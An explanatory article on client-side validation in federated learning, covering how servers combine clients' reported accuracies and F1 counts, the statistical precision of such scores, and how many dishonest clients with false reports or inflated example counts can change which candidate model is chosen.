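# Client-side validation of candidate models in federated learning, and what tampered test sets do to it

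## What is client-side validation, and why would a server rely on it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients. These may be hospitals, companies, vehicles or phones. A central server coordinates the work. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the changed model back to the server without sharing the records.

Client-side validation applies the same arrangement to testing. The server sends a model to some of the clients, and each client tests it on its own examples and sends back only how often the model was right. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, call this federated evaluation and point out that evaluation is hardly a problem in ordinary machine learning, where one party holds all the data and can test whatever it likes. In a federation, the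 server acts on results that clients computed from data it has never seen.

### One round of training

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* describes 21 hospitals in Brazil that trained a model in this way to predict which patients admitted with COVID-19 would die. Together they held data on 17,022 patients, and the model used 22 facts about each one. In every round, each hospital trained the model on its own patients and sent the server the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The server combined these into one updated global model and sent it back. They repeated this until the model stopped improving. The usual way to combine parameters is federated averaging (FedAvg), which gives more weight to hospitals with more records.

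A network of phones is too large for every device to take part each time, so the server draws a sample. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write the update as

G′ = G + (λ/N) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where G is the current global model, Lᵢ is the version that client i returns, and the sum runs over the n sampled clients out of N. The learning rate λ sets how far the global model moves. At λ = N/n the plain average of the returned models replaces it entirely.

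The clients' data are rarely alike. In Brazil, six hospitals in the Southeast held 7,302 of the patients and four in the South held 1,587. Patients, equipment and record-keeping can differ too. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) because the distribution differs from client to client.

Some clients may also be malicious, or Byzantine, and send anything they like, alone or in coordination with others. The server often cannot tell which client sent what. A local model can leak the data it was trained on, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' messages. Andreina and colleagues consider some such protection necessary, but it means nobody can hold a client to account for its own contribution. The server can still inspect the combined model, but it needs labelled test data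 to do so.

### Why the server has no good test set of its own

Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLAM* that the server has no data in many federations, such as those in healthcare and energy. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, list reasons for hospitals not to share data, including liability for theft or misuse, privacy law in the United States and Europe, and the damage to public trust if someone traces records back to patients. Preparing data for release also costs money, and the hospital may carry most of the risk while the model's developer gets most of the benefit. A test score reveals far less than the data would, and by their account it generally carries orders of magnitude less information than the parameter updates clients send during training.

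The server could still put together a small test set from public data or a few volunteers, but that set could miss poor performance at other institutions. The best evidence comes from a competition described in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025), in which 41 models that outline brain tumours in MRI scans were sent to 32 institutions on six continents for testing. Only the testing was federated, because the competitors had trained the models in the ordinary way, on pooled data. Average quality was good, but performance dropped at several institutions, and scores varied much more between institutions than between the top models at any one institution. A test set from a few of the better sites would have shown the good average but not the drops elsewhere.

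A fixed test set also becomes outdated. Clients collect new data, join, leave and break down, and Stricker and colleagues note that each of these changes can alter a model's evaluation results.

Andreina and colleagues compared testing by the server with testing by clients, using a check for unusual changes in a model's errors. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the server between 1% and 10% of the data. When the check compared each model with the last 10 or 20 accepted ones, the server alone raised a false alarm on 11% to 19% of clean updates. With ten clients testing, the rate was at most about 4%. Some of that gain must come from the voting rule rather than the clients' data, because five of the ten clients had to object before the server rejected a model, and five simultaneous false alarms are rarer than one.

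A server that has good data of its own doesn't need clients to evaluate the models. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris et al., 2025) assumes such a server. The server computes the loss of each client's model on its trusted dataset (the loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and sorts the models from lowest to highest. Starting with the best model, it adds the others to the average one at a time, in order, and stops as soon as the loss no longer falls. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, eight of the ten clients trained on deliberately wrong labels, and the data was only mildly skewed. FedGreed averaged 96.8% accuracy over the rounds under attack, compared with 1.1% for plain averaging.

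In this experiment, however, the server's data were representative by construction, because they came from the benchmark's own test set, with half used to choose models and the other half to measure the result. Most servers don't have such data. Even with it, the method failed in some cases where the clients' data were strongly skewed. On CIFAR-10, three clients that added random noise to their updates reduced its accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the same attack reduced it to 19.4%, while Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps the updates lying closest together and uses no test data, reached 79.8%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when each client holds only a few classes, an honest client's model may improve so little on the server's data that its loss is similar to a malicious client's.

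### Where the candidates come from

A candidate model is a version of the global model that the server is considering but has not yet adopted. In the simplest case there are two candidates, the model before an update and the model after it, and the server only has to decide whether to accept the update.

Saved checkpoints are another source of candidate models. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes three sites that trained a model together for 50 rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 to 15 rounds, and later rounds helped some sites and hurt others. The software kept only the final parameters, so the team fixed the number of rounds in advance and acknowledged that 50 might not have been the best choice. If the software had saved the model every few rounds, the sites could have tested and compared the versions.

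Training settings matter too. The same team found that more local training per round caused an abrupt loss of quality. A server can run several settings and compare the results. It can also combine one set of local models by several rules. In a separate part of the brain-tumour competition, seven teams submitted complete methods for federated training, and six of them used a weighted average. The weights depended on the size of a site's dataset, on how far its model was from the average, or on how the model had scored in the previous round. Each choice leads to a different global model.

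Finally, the server can average subsets of the updates. N clients give 2^N − 1 subsets, over a thousand for ten clients, so FedGreed considers at most N of them. To average subsets, the server must see each client's model separately. Secure aggregation prevents this, so it is incompatible with FedGreed as published, but the server can still compare checkpoints or the models before and after an update.

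### The protocol, step by step

Suppose a hospital federation has two candidate models, A and B. The server first picks validators, the clients that will test the models. Andreina and colleagues draw ten at random each round, so an attacker cannot know in advance whether its clients will be chosen. Random sampling helps only if each name on the server's list belongs to a separate party. Andreina and colleagues describe federated learning among phones as permissionless because any device can join. One attacker can then register many fake identities, called sybils, and expect some of them to appear in most samples. This risk is much lower in a consortium of named hospitals under contract.

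The server then sends the parameters of A and B to each validator, perhaps with instructions on how many examples to use. The validator runs each candidate on its local test set, the labelled examples it has kept out of training because a model may do well on its training examples simply by having memorised them. Testing takes much less computation than training. As *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) explains, testing needs only the forward pass, in which the model turns inputs into predictions, and omits the computationally heavier backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters.

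Accuracy is the fraction of examples a model predicts correctly. If a validator has 400 test examples, and A gets 364 right and B gets 372, it reports accuracies of 0.91 and 0.93, each with a count of 400. The server then computes a weighted accuracy for each candidate, an average that gives more weight to validators that declare more examples, and adopts the candidate with the higher score. If there is only one candidate, the server compares its score with a threshold or with the current model's score, and keeps the current model if the new one falls short.

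For each candidate, the device sends the server two numbers, the accuracy and the example count. Many systems add the loss, and the message also identifies the client and the model. The examples, their labels and the individual predictions stay on the device, as does any evidence that the test took place. The server sends much more, since every validator receives the complete candidates. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models to test sites creates its own risk. A malicious validator could study a model before the server has adopted it.

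In practice, validation doesn't always run smoothly. In the brain-tumour competition, it took several weeks to get the software working at all sites, and technical faults left five institutions with results for only some of the models. Different candidates may therefore be scored by different sets of validators, which makes small differences between their scores hard to interpret. Labels can also be wrong by accident. After the competition, Zenk and colleagues inspected 1,201 test cases that 16 institutions were able to share, which the server could not have done under the ordinary protocol. They found major annotation errors in 125 of the cases, about one in ten.

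### Monitoring, choosing and rejecting

A server can use the reports in three ways, and a wrong number does different damage in each.

In monitoring, people watch the score over the rounds and use it to decide whether to deploy the model, retrain it or change its design. A false score can mislead them, but they can weigh it against whatever else they know.

When choosing among candidates, the server automatically adopts the one with the best score, so only their order matters. Gyftodimos, Chiotis and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind to detect abnormal messages on a car's internal network. The model is a collection of decision trees, which the server cannot average as it would ordinary parameters. Instead, each client trains a new component to correct the model's remaining errors on local data, tests the enlarged model on a local validation set, and sends the component and the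 result to the server. The server adds the components that performed best. This is a weak form of client-side validation because each client tests the component it made.

A server can use client-side tests as a defence by rejecting updates that clients judge to be poisoned. The main worry is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes a model err on inputs chosen by an attacker and act normally on the rest. In one of the attacks that Andreina and colleagues used, the model learned to label cars in front of a striped background as birds. Few local test sets contain such pictures, so overall accuracy may hardly change. The validators in their scheme therefore look at errors class by class and return a verdict of clean or poisoned instead of an accuracy. The server discards the update if the number of "poisoned" votes reaches a set quorum. Malicious validators can pass a poisoned model as clean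 or vote down good ones until training stalls.

### What current software offers

Flower, the open-source framework that the Brazilian hospitals used, has built-in support for testing on the server and on the clients. According to Flower's *Federated evaluation* guide, the developer writes a function that runs on the client and returns the loss, the accuracy and the number of test examples. One setting fixes the share of connected clients that test the model. At 0.1, with 100 clients connected, the server picks ten at random. The default is 1.0, or all clients, according to Flower's *FedAvg* reference. The server then averages the reported metrics, weighted by each client's number of test examples. Flower's *Aggregate evaluation results* explains that a developer can substitute another rule, such as taking the lowest value that any client reported.

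In the sample code in the first of these guides, the server tells clients to test on five batches of 32 examples, at most 160 in total, in each of the first three rounds, but the function returns the full length of the client's test set. A client with 10,000 test examples would therefore get a weight of 10,000 for a test on 160. This can happen without any cheating, because the count is whatever the client's code returns.

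NVIDIA FLARE, a framework common in medical research, divides the job among several tools. NVIDIA's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation* page describes a workflow in which every site receives the clients' models and the global model, and the server collects a table of each model's performance on each site's data. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.cross_site_eval* (2024) shows that the developer can supply a list of server models, so that several checkpoints can go out in one run. A simpler recipe, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.pt.recipes.fedeval* (2025), sends a single saved checkpoint to the clients and logs the metrics that each returns. OpenFL's *Federated Evaluation* guide describes much the same steps for a third framework, with the server combining the clients' metrics at the end.

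These tools leave the decision to the developer, but FLARE also has a model selector that makes it automatically, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.widgets.intime_model_selector* (2022). Each client attaches a validation score to its training update, the server averages the scores, and if the average beats the best one so far, the server marks the current global model as the new best. Unlike Flower, the selector gives every client the same weight by default, whatever the size of its test set, though a developer can set weights by hand or tie them to the amount of local training. The clients that report can also change from round to round, so a new best score may reflect a different group of hospitals rather than a better model. Before averaging a score, the selector checks that it is present and belongs to the current round, but not that an accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

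## How does the server turn local accuracies into one score?

The usual score is the weighted accuracy. If validator k declares nₖ test examples and reports accuracy aₖ for a candidate, the candidate's score is

S = Σ nₖaₖ / Σ nₖ

where both sums run over all the validators. The fraction nₖ / Σ nₖ is validator k's weight share. A hospital that declares 400 of 2,000 examples has a weight share of 20%, so if its reported accuracy rises by ten percentage points, the score rises by two.

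This is the accuracy the server would get if it could pool all the test sets and run the candidate on them itself. Each product nₖaₖ is validator k's number of correct predictions, cₖ, so the score becomes

S = Σ cₖ / Σ nₖ

or all correct predictions divided by all examples. Stricker and colleagues prove the identity for any number of classes. It assumes that every validator runs the same fixed model, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The pooled set is a plain concatenation, so a patient with records at two hospitals counts twice. The declared sizes must also be true, which the server cannot check.

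Because the score needs only the totals of cₖ and nₖ, it is compatible with secure aggregation.

### Per example or per client

The server could also ignore the sizes and take the plain average of the accuracies. The two rules can choose different models. Suppose three hospitals test candidates A and B:

| | Test examples | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 8,000 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
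| Hospital 2 | 1,500 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hospital 3 | 500 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Size-weighted average | | 0.903 | 0.893 |
| Equal-weight average | | 0.837 | 0.880 |

Candidate A gets 9,030 of the 10,000 examples right and B gets 8,930, so A wins by one percentage point under size weighting. With equal weights, B wins by more than four points. Size weighting gives Hospital 1 80% of the weight, so A wins even though it does worse at both of the other hospitals.

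Size weighting gives the chance that the model is right about a patient drawn at random from the pool, while equal weighting gives its expected accuracy at a hospital drawn at random. Stricker and colleagues argue that the choice should follow the training objective. Federated averaging normally counts every training example equally, and size weights do the same for test examples. Some training methods change that objective, and a size-weighted score can then understate or overstate how well the model meets it.

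Weighting clients equally makes the score a better measure of fairness. Fairness matters in a small federation of competing companies, where a member that gains nothing from the shared model may leave, however good the model is for the largest member. Equal weights also suit a model meant for clients outside the federation. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2024) treats the tested clients as a random sample from a larger population. Under that assumption, the equal-weight average is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected accuracy at a new client.

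If the server weights all clients equally, a client with ten test examples counts as much as one with ten thousand, even though ten examples give a very rough accuracy. Weighting by test set size can mislead too, since a hospital may have a large test set because it keeps better records rather than because it has more patients. If the server has the number of patients the model will serve at each site, weighting by that number is better than either rule.

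Both averages can hide poor results at individual clients. Najafi and colleagues also consider the share of clients whose loss exceeds a chosen threshold, and a server can likewise compute the share whose accuracy falls below one. In the example, A falls below 0.85 at two of the three hospitals and B at none. A server that receives separate reports can compute all of these figures from them. Researchers often publish only one, and Stricker and colleagues found both kinds of weights in use, so accuracies from two papers may not be comparable.

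Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, compared three ways of combining clients' opinions, though on a different decision. LoRA adapts a large model cheaply by freezing its original weights and adding two small trainable matrices to each layer. In their method, the server chooses which of the two matrices to train next in each layer. The clients send scores based on the slope and curvature of their loss, and no test accuracies. The task was MNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

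| Rule | Accuracy, familiar kinds of text | Accuracy, new kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.56% ± 1.51 | 76.31% ± 2.38 |
| Size-weighted average | 75.50% ± 1.58 | 76.60% ± 1.97 |
| Equal-weight average | 74.48% ± 0.04 | 75.15% ± 0.35 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations between training runs. The results are thin evidence that the rule matters, though Kim and colleagues take them as a sign that it does. There were only three or six clients (the paper gives both numbers for its MNLI experiments), and the differences of one to one and a half points are no larger than the variation between runs of the two better rules. Equal weighting scored lowest but varied by far the least between runs, and Kim and colleagues kept it as their default.

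### Metrics that can and cannot be averaged

Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never diagnoses it is 98% accurate. Many teams therefore use the F1 score, which ignores the easy negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the cases the model finds, FP (false positives) its false alarms, and FN (false negatives) the cases it misses.

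Averaging local F1 scores doesn't give the F1 of the pooled data, and it can select the wrong candidate. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 test patients each, but 100 patients at the first have the disease and only four at the second:

| | A: TP, FP, FN | F1 of A | B: TP, FP, FN | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 90, 10, 10 | 0.900 | 88, 12, 12 | 0.880 |
| Hospital 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.333 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.750 |
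| Average of the two F1 scores | | 0.617 | | 0.815 |
| F1 from summed counts | 91, 11, 13 | 0.883 | 91, 13, 13 | 0.875 |

The average puts B far ahead because of two patients at the second hospital. On the pooled data, both candidates find 91 cases, and A scores higher because it raises fewer false alarms. Weighting by test set size doesn't help, since the hospitals' test sets are equally large. Such weighting works for accuracy because its denominator is the number of examples, but the denominator of F1 depends on how many cases there are and how many alarms the model raises.

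If clients send their counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the server can calculate exactly the F1 it would get by pooling their test sets. Wang, Si and Zhao (2021), in *A Federated Learning Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, did this for electricity companies that wanted to infer from a household's total power use which appliances were on. After each training round, every company tested the new global model and returned its counts. The server summed them, calculated a single F1, and at the end kept the model from the round with the highest value.

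Stricker and colleagues turn the idea into a general method called FLAM. They define an aggregatable measure as a quantity whose value on the pooled data equals the sum of its values on the local datasets. Clients compute these measures, and the server adds them up before calculating the metric from the totals. For F1 averaged over several classes, each client sends two numbers per class: the count of true positives, and the combined count of false positives and false negatives. If the F1 is weighted by class size, each client also sends the number of examples it has in each class.

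In tests with four clients and several kinds of uneven data, ordinary size-weighted averaging matched the pooled accuracy exactly. It also matched the pooled weighted recall, which is the share of each class that the model finds, averaged with weights for class size. Weighted recall is algebraically identical to accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. Weighted precision, the corresponding average for how often the model's predictions of each class are right, was off by as much as 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. Macro precision, recall and F1, which give every class equal weight, also deviated, as did weighted F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure designed for unbalanced classes. The errors were larger when the clients' local values differed more, and they disappeared with summed measures.

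Flower's default average, weighted by example counts, is therefore exact for accuracy and generally wrong for F1.

Averaging the clients' scores can also be inaccurate when the model predicts quantities. In a test on solar power forecasts, it gave an error of up to 0.26 in R², the fraction of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. R² compares the model's squared errors with the squared distances of the true values from their mean. This must be the mean over all clients, so Stricker and colleagues have the clients work it out first. The clients could instead send the count, sum and sum of squares of their true values, from which the server can calculate the mean and the total of the squared distances.

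Counts reveal more about a hospital's data than a single accuracy does. Counts for each class can show how many of its patients have a given disease. Combining false positives and false negatives into one number hides a little of this information, and secure aggregation can prevent the server from seeing each hospital's counts.

### How precise the score is

Even if every client is honest, the score is an estimate from a limited number of examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, for an accuracy a measured on n independent examples:

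SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

At an accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 examples in total and 0.30 points with 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 1.9 and 0.6 points respectively. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

To choose between candidates, the server needs the error of the difference between them. If each candidate ran on its own random examples, the two errors would combine to √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 0.43 points for the hospitals above. But both candidates run on the same examples, and a blurred scan is likely to defeat both. Much of the luck cancels out. The difference then depends only on the examples that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a fraction q of the total and the difference in accuracy is d, the paired standard error is

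SE = √((q − d²)/n)

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The fraction q was therefore 15% instead of 38%, which cuts the standard error of a small difference in accuracy by more than a third. Getting the same reduction without pairing would take about two and a half times as many images.

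Two checkpoints from one training run are probably more alike than two ImageNet models of different designs. If A and B differ in correctness on 6% of the 10,000 hospital examples, the paired standard error is about 0.24 points, a quarter of A's one-point lead. This lead is the honest gap, the difference in weighted accuracy across honest clients only.

The usual report consists of two accuracies and a count, so it doesn't contain q. The server can work out the difference in accuracy, but not how many examples the candidates disagreed on. Validators could fix this by also sending the number of examples only A got right and the number only B got right, which the server can sum across clients.

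Language models add another source of error because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, or 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating its test doesn't reduce the error.

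### When only a few clients test

The standard errors so far treat every example as an independent draw. But examples from one hospital share its scanners, staff and patients, so a candidate that does poorly on one of its scans may do poorly on many. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests where several questions concern one passage. On one such test, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

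With clients as the groups, Miller's formula for a paired comparison becomes

SE = (1/N) · √(Σ nₖ²(dₖ − d)²)

where N is the total number of examples, dₖ is the difference between the candidates at client k, and d is the overall difference. The server can calculate this from ordinary reports. For the three hospitals it gives 2.0 points, twice A's lead. The estimate is itself crude with so few clients, but it changes the conclusion. A is clearly better on the combined patients of these three hospitals, and there is almost no evidence that it would be better at others.

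More examples from the same hospitals would not help much. Najafi and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the equal-weight average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it has two terms: one shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of clients, and the other is the average of 1/√nₖ, where nₖ is the number of test examples at client k. Larger test sets reduce only the second term. If a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of five points, the average over a random sample of ten hospitals has a standard error of at least about 1.6 points, however many patients each hospital tests.

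Weighting by size makes the average less precise when client sizes are very unequal. If accuracy has the same variance at every client, the weighted average is as precise as an equal-weight average of 1/Σwₖ² clients, where wₖ is client k's share of the weight. For the three hospitals, with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, that is about 1.5 clients.

Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured how such errors affect the choice of model. They trained models under 128 combinations of training settings on each of four datasets, two of images and two of text. In each trial they drew 16 combinations, picked the one that scored best on a random sample of validators, and checked its error on all the validators. Small samples raised the median error of the chosen model by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the others. Sampling about 100 clients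 came close to testing on all of them. That is encouraging for a phone network with thousands of validators, as in the text datasets, but CIFAR-10 had only 100 validators in total.

To isolate the effect of non-IID data, Kuo and colleagues mixed the validators' examples to make their test sets more alike. This improved choices based on small samples of clients. It made no difference when all the clients took part, as the pooled-data identity would suggest, because moving examples between clients does not change the pool.

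Client availability caused the worst failures. A phone may join a test only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the sample is rarely random. Kuo and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which honest clients were more likely to take part the better the candidate worked for them. On CIFAR-10, with few clients sampled, the chosen models had error rates around 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Some bad models made no errors on a few clients, and those clients were the ones reporting.

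Privacy protection can add more noise than client sampling does. Under differential privacy, random noise hides whether any one client took part. In Kuo and colleagues' scheme, the noise added to each accuracy averages M/(ε|S|) in size, where M is the number of evaluations, |S| is the number of clients in each, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For 16 candidates, 100 clients and ε = 1, the average is 16 percentage points. They weighted clients equally in all their private experiments because the noise must cover the largest change one client can cause, and weighting by test set size would make that change depend on how large the client's test set is. With ε = 1 and less than 1% of clients sampled, choosing by score was about as good as choosing at random. In such conditions, choosing the settings on a public dataset at the server often worked better, even when the dataset seemed unrelated.

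*DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment. It divided 250 clients into small groups, each of which evaluated one candidate combination of settings. With only two or three clients per candidate, the choice was no better than guessing, even without privacy noise and with MNIST data divided almost evenly. Because different clients evaluated each candidate, the comparison also lost the benefit of pairing. The clients trained their own models instead of testing a shared one, so random variation in training added further noise.

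Liebenow and colleagues also compared votes with accuracies. In their main method, each client votes for its few best candidates. In a variant, it submits its measured accuracies for those candidates. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, the two did similarly under weak privacy, but accuracies led to clearly worse choices when ε was 3 or less. A vote always counts as 1 and an accuracy is smaller, so the same amount of noise distorts accuracies more.

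### The best of many noisy scores

A server that tests many candidates and adopts the winner will usually overestimate it. The highest score tends to belong to a candidate that is both good and lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size when the test data are fresh:

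overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The symbol κ is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of K random draws from a normal distribution lies on average. For ten candidates, κ is 1.54.

If ten candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.90, the validators hold 1,000 examples in total and the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will appear about 1.5 points more accurate than it is. Similar candidates get many of the same examples right or wrong, which reduces the overstatement. If any two of the ten differ in correctness on 6% of the examples, it is about 0.8 points. Adding candidates increases the overstatement surprisingly little, since κ rises only to 2.5 for a hundred of them.

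The clearest measurements come from public rankings of language models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were overstated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 systems on 500 programming tasks, it lowered the two leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that scores were consistently biased upward when researchers tuned a model's setup and reported the winning setup's own score.

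When validators test all candidates on the same data, the one with the highest score is still usually the best choice, even if that score is inflated. The inflation matters when the server compares the score with a fixed threshold or with a score from another group of validators. It also matters when some candidates were tested on fewer examples than others, because noisier scores are more likely to be the highest by luck.

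Accepting or rejecting single updates has the same problem. Suppose an update lowers accuracy by one point, and the standard error of the comparison is also one point. About 16% of the time, the test will show an improvement and the server will accept the update. In those cases, according to the same paper on self-improvement loops, the measured change is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the server records an average gain of about half a point even though accuracy fell by one point.

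Using the same validators round after round can make the scores less accurate, because later candidates depend on earlier scores. Mania and colleagues note that, with n test examples, the error for k models chosen in advance grows only as √(log(k)/n), but deliberately building on past results can push it to √(k/n). In practice, new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 showed little or no overfitting to the original test sets after years of reuse, which Mania and colleagues attribute partly to how similar the models are.

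Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models again. This requires each model's result on every task, which a federated server doesn't have. They also used a simpler check that the server could adopt, which ranks the models on one half of the tasks and scores them on the other. Across their benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points. In a federation, the server can split the validators instead of the examples, using one half to choose the model and the other to measure its accuracy. Only half as many clients then help choose the model, but the second half's score isn't inflated by the luck that may have helped the model win.

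## How many dishonest clients does it take to change the chosen model?

Chance errors in the weighted accuracy shrink as honest clients test more examples, but a dishonest client chooses which way its false report pushes the score. Whether that report changes the server's choice depends on the client's share of the total weight, how far the report is from the true accuracy, and how close the candidates' scores are.

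### The flip condition

Suppose the honest clients alone would give candidate A a weighted accuracy of a, and candidate B a weighted accuracy of a − D, where D is the honest gap. Malicious clients hold a weight share b, and they all report 0 for A and 1 for B. The scores are then

S(A) = (1 − b) · a

S(B) = (1 − b) · (a − D) + b

B wins if b is larger than (1 − b) · D, which rearranges to

b > D / (1 + D)

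When A leads by two points, D is 0.02 and the threshold is 1.96% of the weight. D can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed one half. Malicious clients with a majority of the weight can therefore always get the model they want, but they usually need far less.

Equivalently, dishonest clients with a share b of the weight can overturn any honest gap smaller than b/(1 − b). With ten equally weighted validators, one dishonest client has 10% of the weight and can overturn a lead of up to 11 points. With equal weights, a two-point lead survives one dishonest client only if more than 50 honest clients report.

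The attackers' share varies from round to round because the server samples validators at random. If 1% of the phones in a large network are malicious and the server draws ten validators, about one round in ten will include at least one malicious phone, which gives the attacker at least 10% of the weight in that round.

The condition also limits the damage from a single choice. Attackers with 1% of the weight can install only a model within about a point of the best candidate on honest clients' data. The losses may add up if the server chooses again every round.

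D is the gap the honest clients measure, so sampling error can help the attackers. Suppose A is truly two points better and the standard error of the comparison is one point. Without an attack, B is chosen about 2% of the time. Attackers with half the threshold weight, about 1% of the total, raise that to about 16%.

All of this assumes the server rejects accuracies outside the range 0 to 1. NVIDIA's model selector doesn't check the range, so a client that reports an accuracy of 50 for B needs only about a fiftieth as much weight to change the choice. Choosing by average loss has the same weakness, since a loss has no natural upper limit.

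### Lies that look plausible

If the server sees each client's report, an accuracy of 0 for a model that everyone else finds 90% accurate will stand out. Careful attackers would report something more ordinary, with B ahead of A by a false gap g. The condition becomes

b > D / (D + g)

With an honest gap of two points and a false gap of ten, the threshold is 0.02/0.12, or one sixth of the weight. The table gives thresholds for other cases.

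| Honest gap | Attackers report 0 and 1 | False gap of 10 points | False gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 point | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 2 points | 2.0% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

How large a false gap can pass unnoticed depends on how much honest clients differ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) simulated 200 clients, 40% of which were malicious and reported false training losses. The false losses stayed within one standard deviation of the honest mean, where the paper assumed an attacker could plausibly stay hidden. Its defence still reduced the attackers' weight to almost nothing, but it used the direction of their model updates, and validators don't send updates.

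By the same limit, if the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of s across honest clients, attackers who stay one standard deviation from the honest mean need a weight share above D/s to overturn A's mean lead of D. For a two-point lead and a standard deviation of five points, that is 40%. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it falls to about 17%. Non-IID data therefore makes false reports harder to detect. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the honest results ranged from A ahead by three points to B ahead by ten, so another report with B ahead by ten would not stand out.

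With secure aggregation, the server sees only totals, so a dishonest client's reports don't have to be plausible. The client can report an accuracy of 0 for one candidate model and 1 for another without anyone noticing. Unless the protocol checks each hidden message, the client can even claim more correct answers than it has examples.

### Declared size and head count

If the honest clients have N examples, A's lead amounts to N · D correct answers. Attackers who declare M examples between them win when

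M · g > N · D

The number of malicious clients doesn't appear in this condition. Suppose the honest clients have 10,000 examples, of which A gets 9,000 right and B gets 8,800. One malicious client declares 201 examples and reports an accuracy of 0 for A and 1 for B. The totals are now 9,000 correct for A and 9,001 for B, so B wins. If the client instead reported that B was ten percentage points more accurate than A, it would have to declare just over 2,000 examples. A hundred malicious phones that declared one example each would fail, even if they all reported 0 for A and 1 for B.

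For this reason, *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures the strength of an attack by the larger of the attackers' share of the clients and their share of the examples. In a size-weighted score, the attackers' influence depends on their share of the examples, and clients report their own example counts. *Federated Learning* (2021), a signal-processing overview, notes that an unreliable client can therefore corrupt both its own contribution and the way the server processes it, a challenge it describes as unique to federated learning.

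Most of the evidence on false sizes comes from training, where the server weights each client's model by the number of training examples the client declares. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) named lying about this number the weight attack and described two versions. In the first, attackers have far less data than honest clients but claim to have about as much. In the second, they have about as much but claim far more. Shi and colleagues tested only the first version. They reasoned that a server could spot an unusually large claim and ask for proof, but would have no reason to question a claim similar to those of honest clients.

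The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. Honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but every client got equal weight. The attackers trained normally on their images and lied only about how many they had. When eight of the 20 clients were attackers, they held 2.6% of the images and 40% of the weight.

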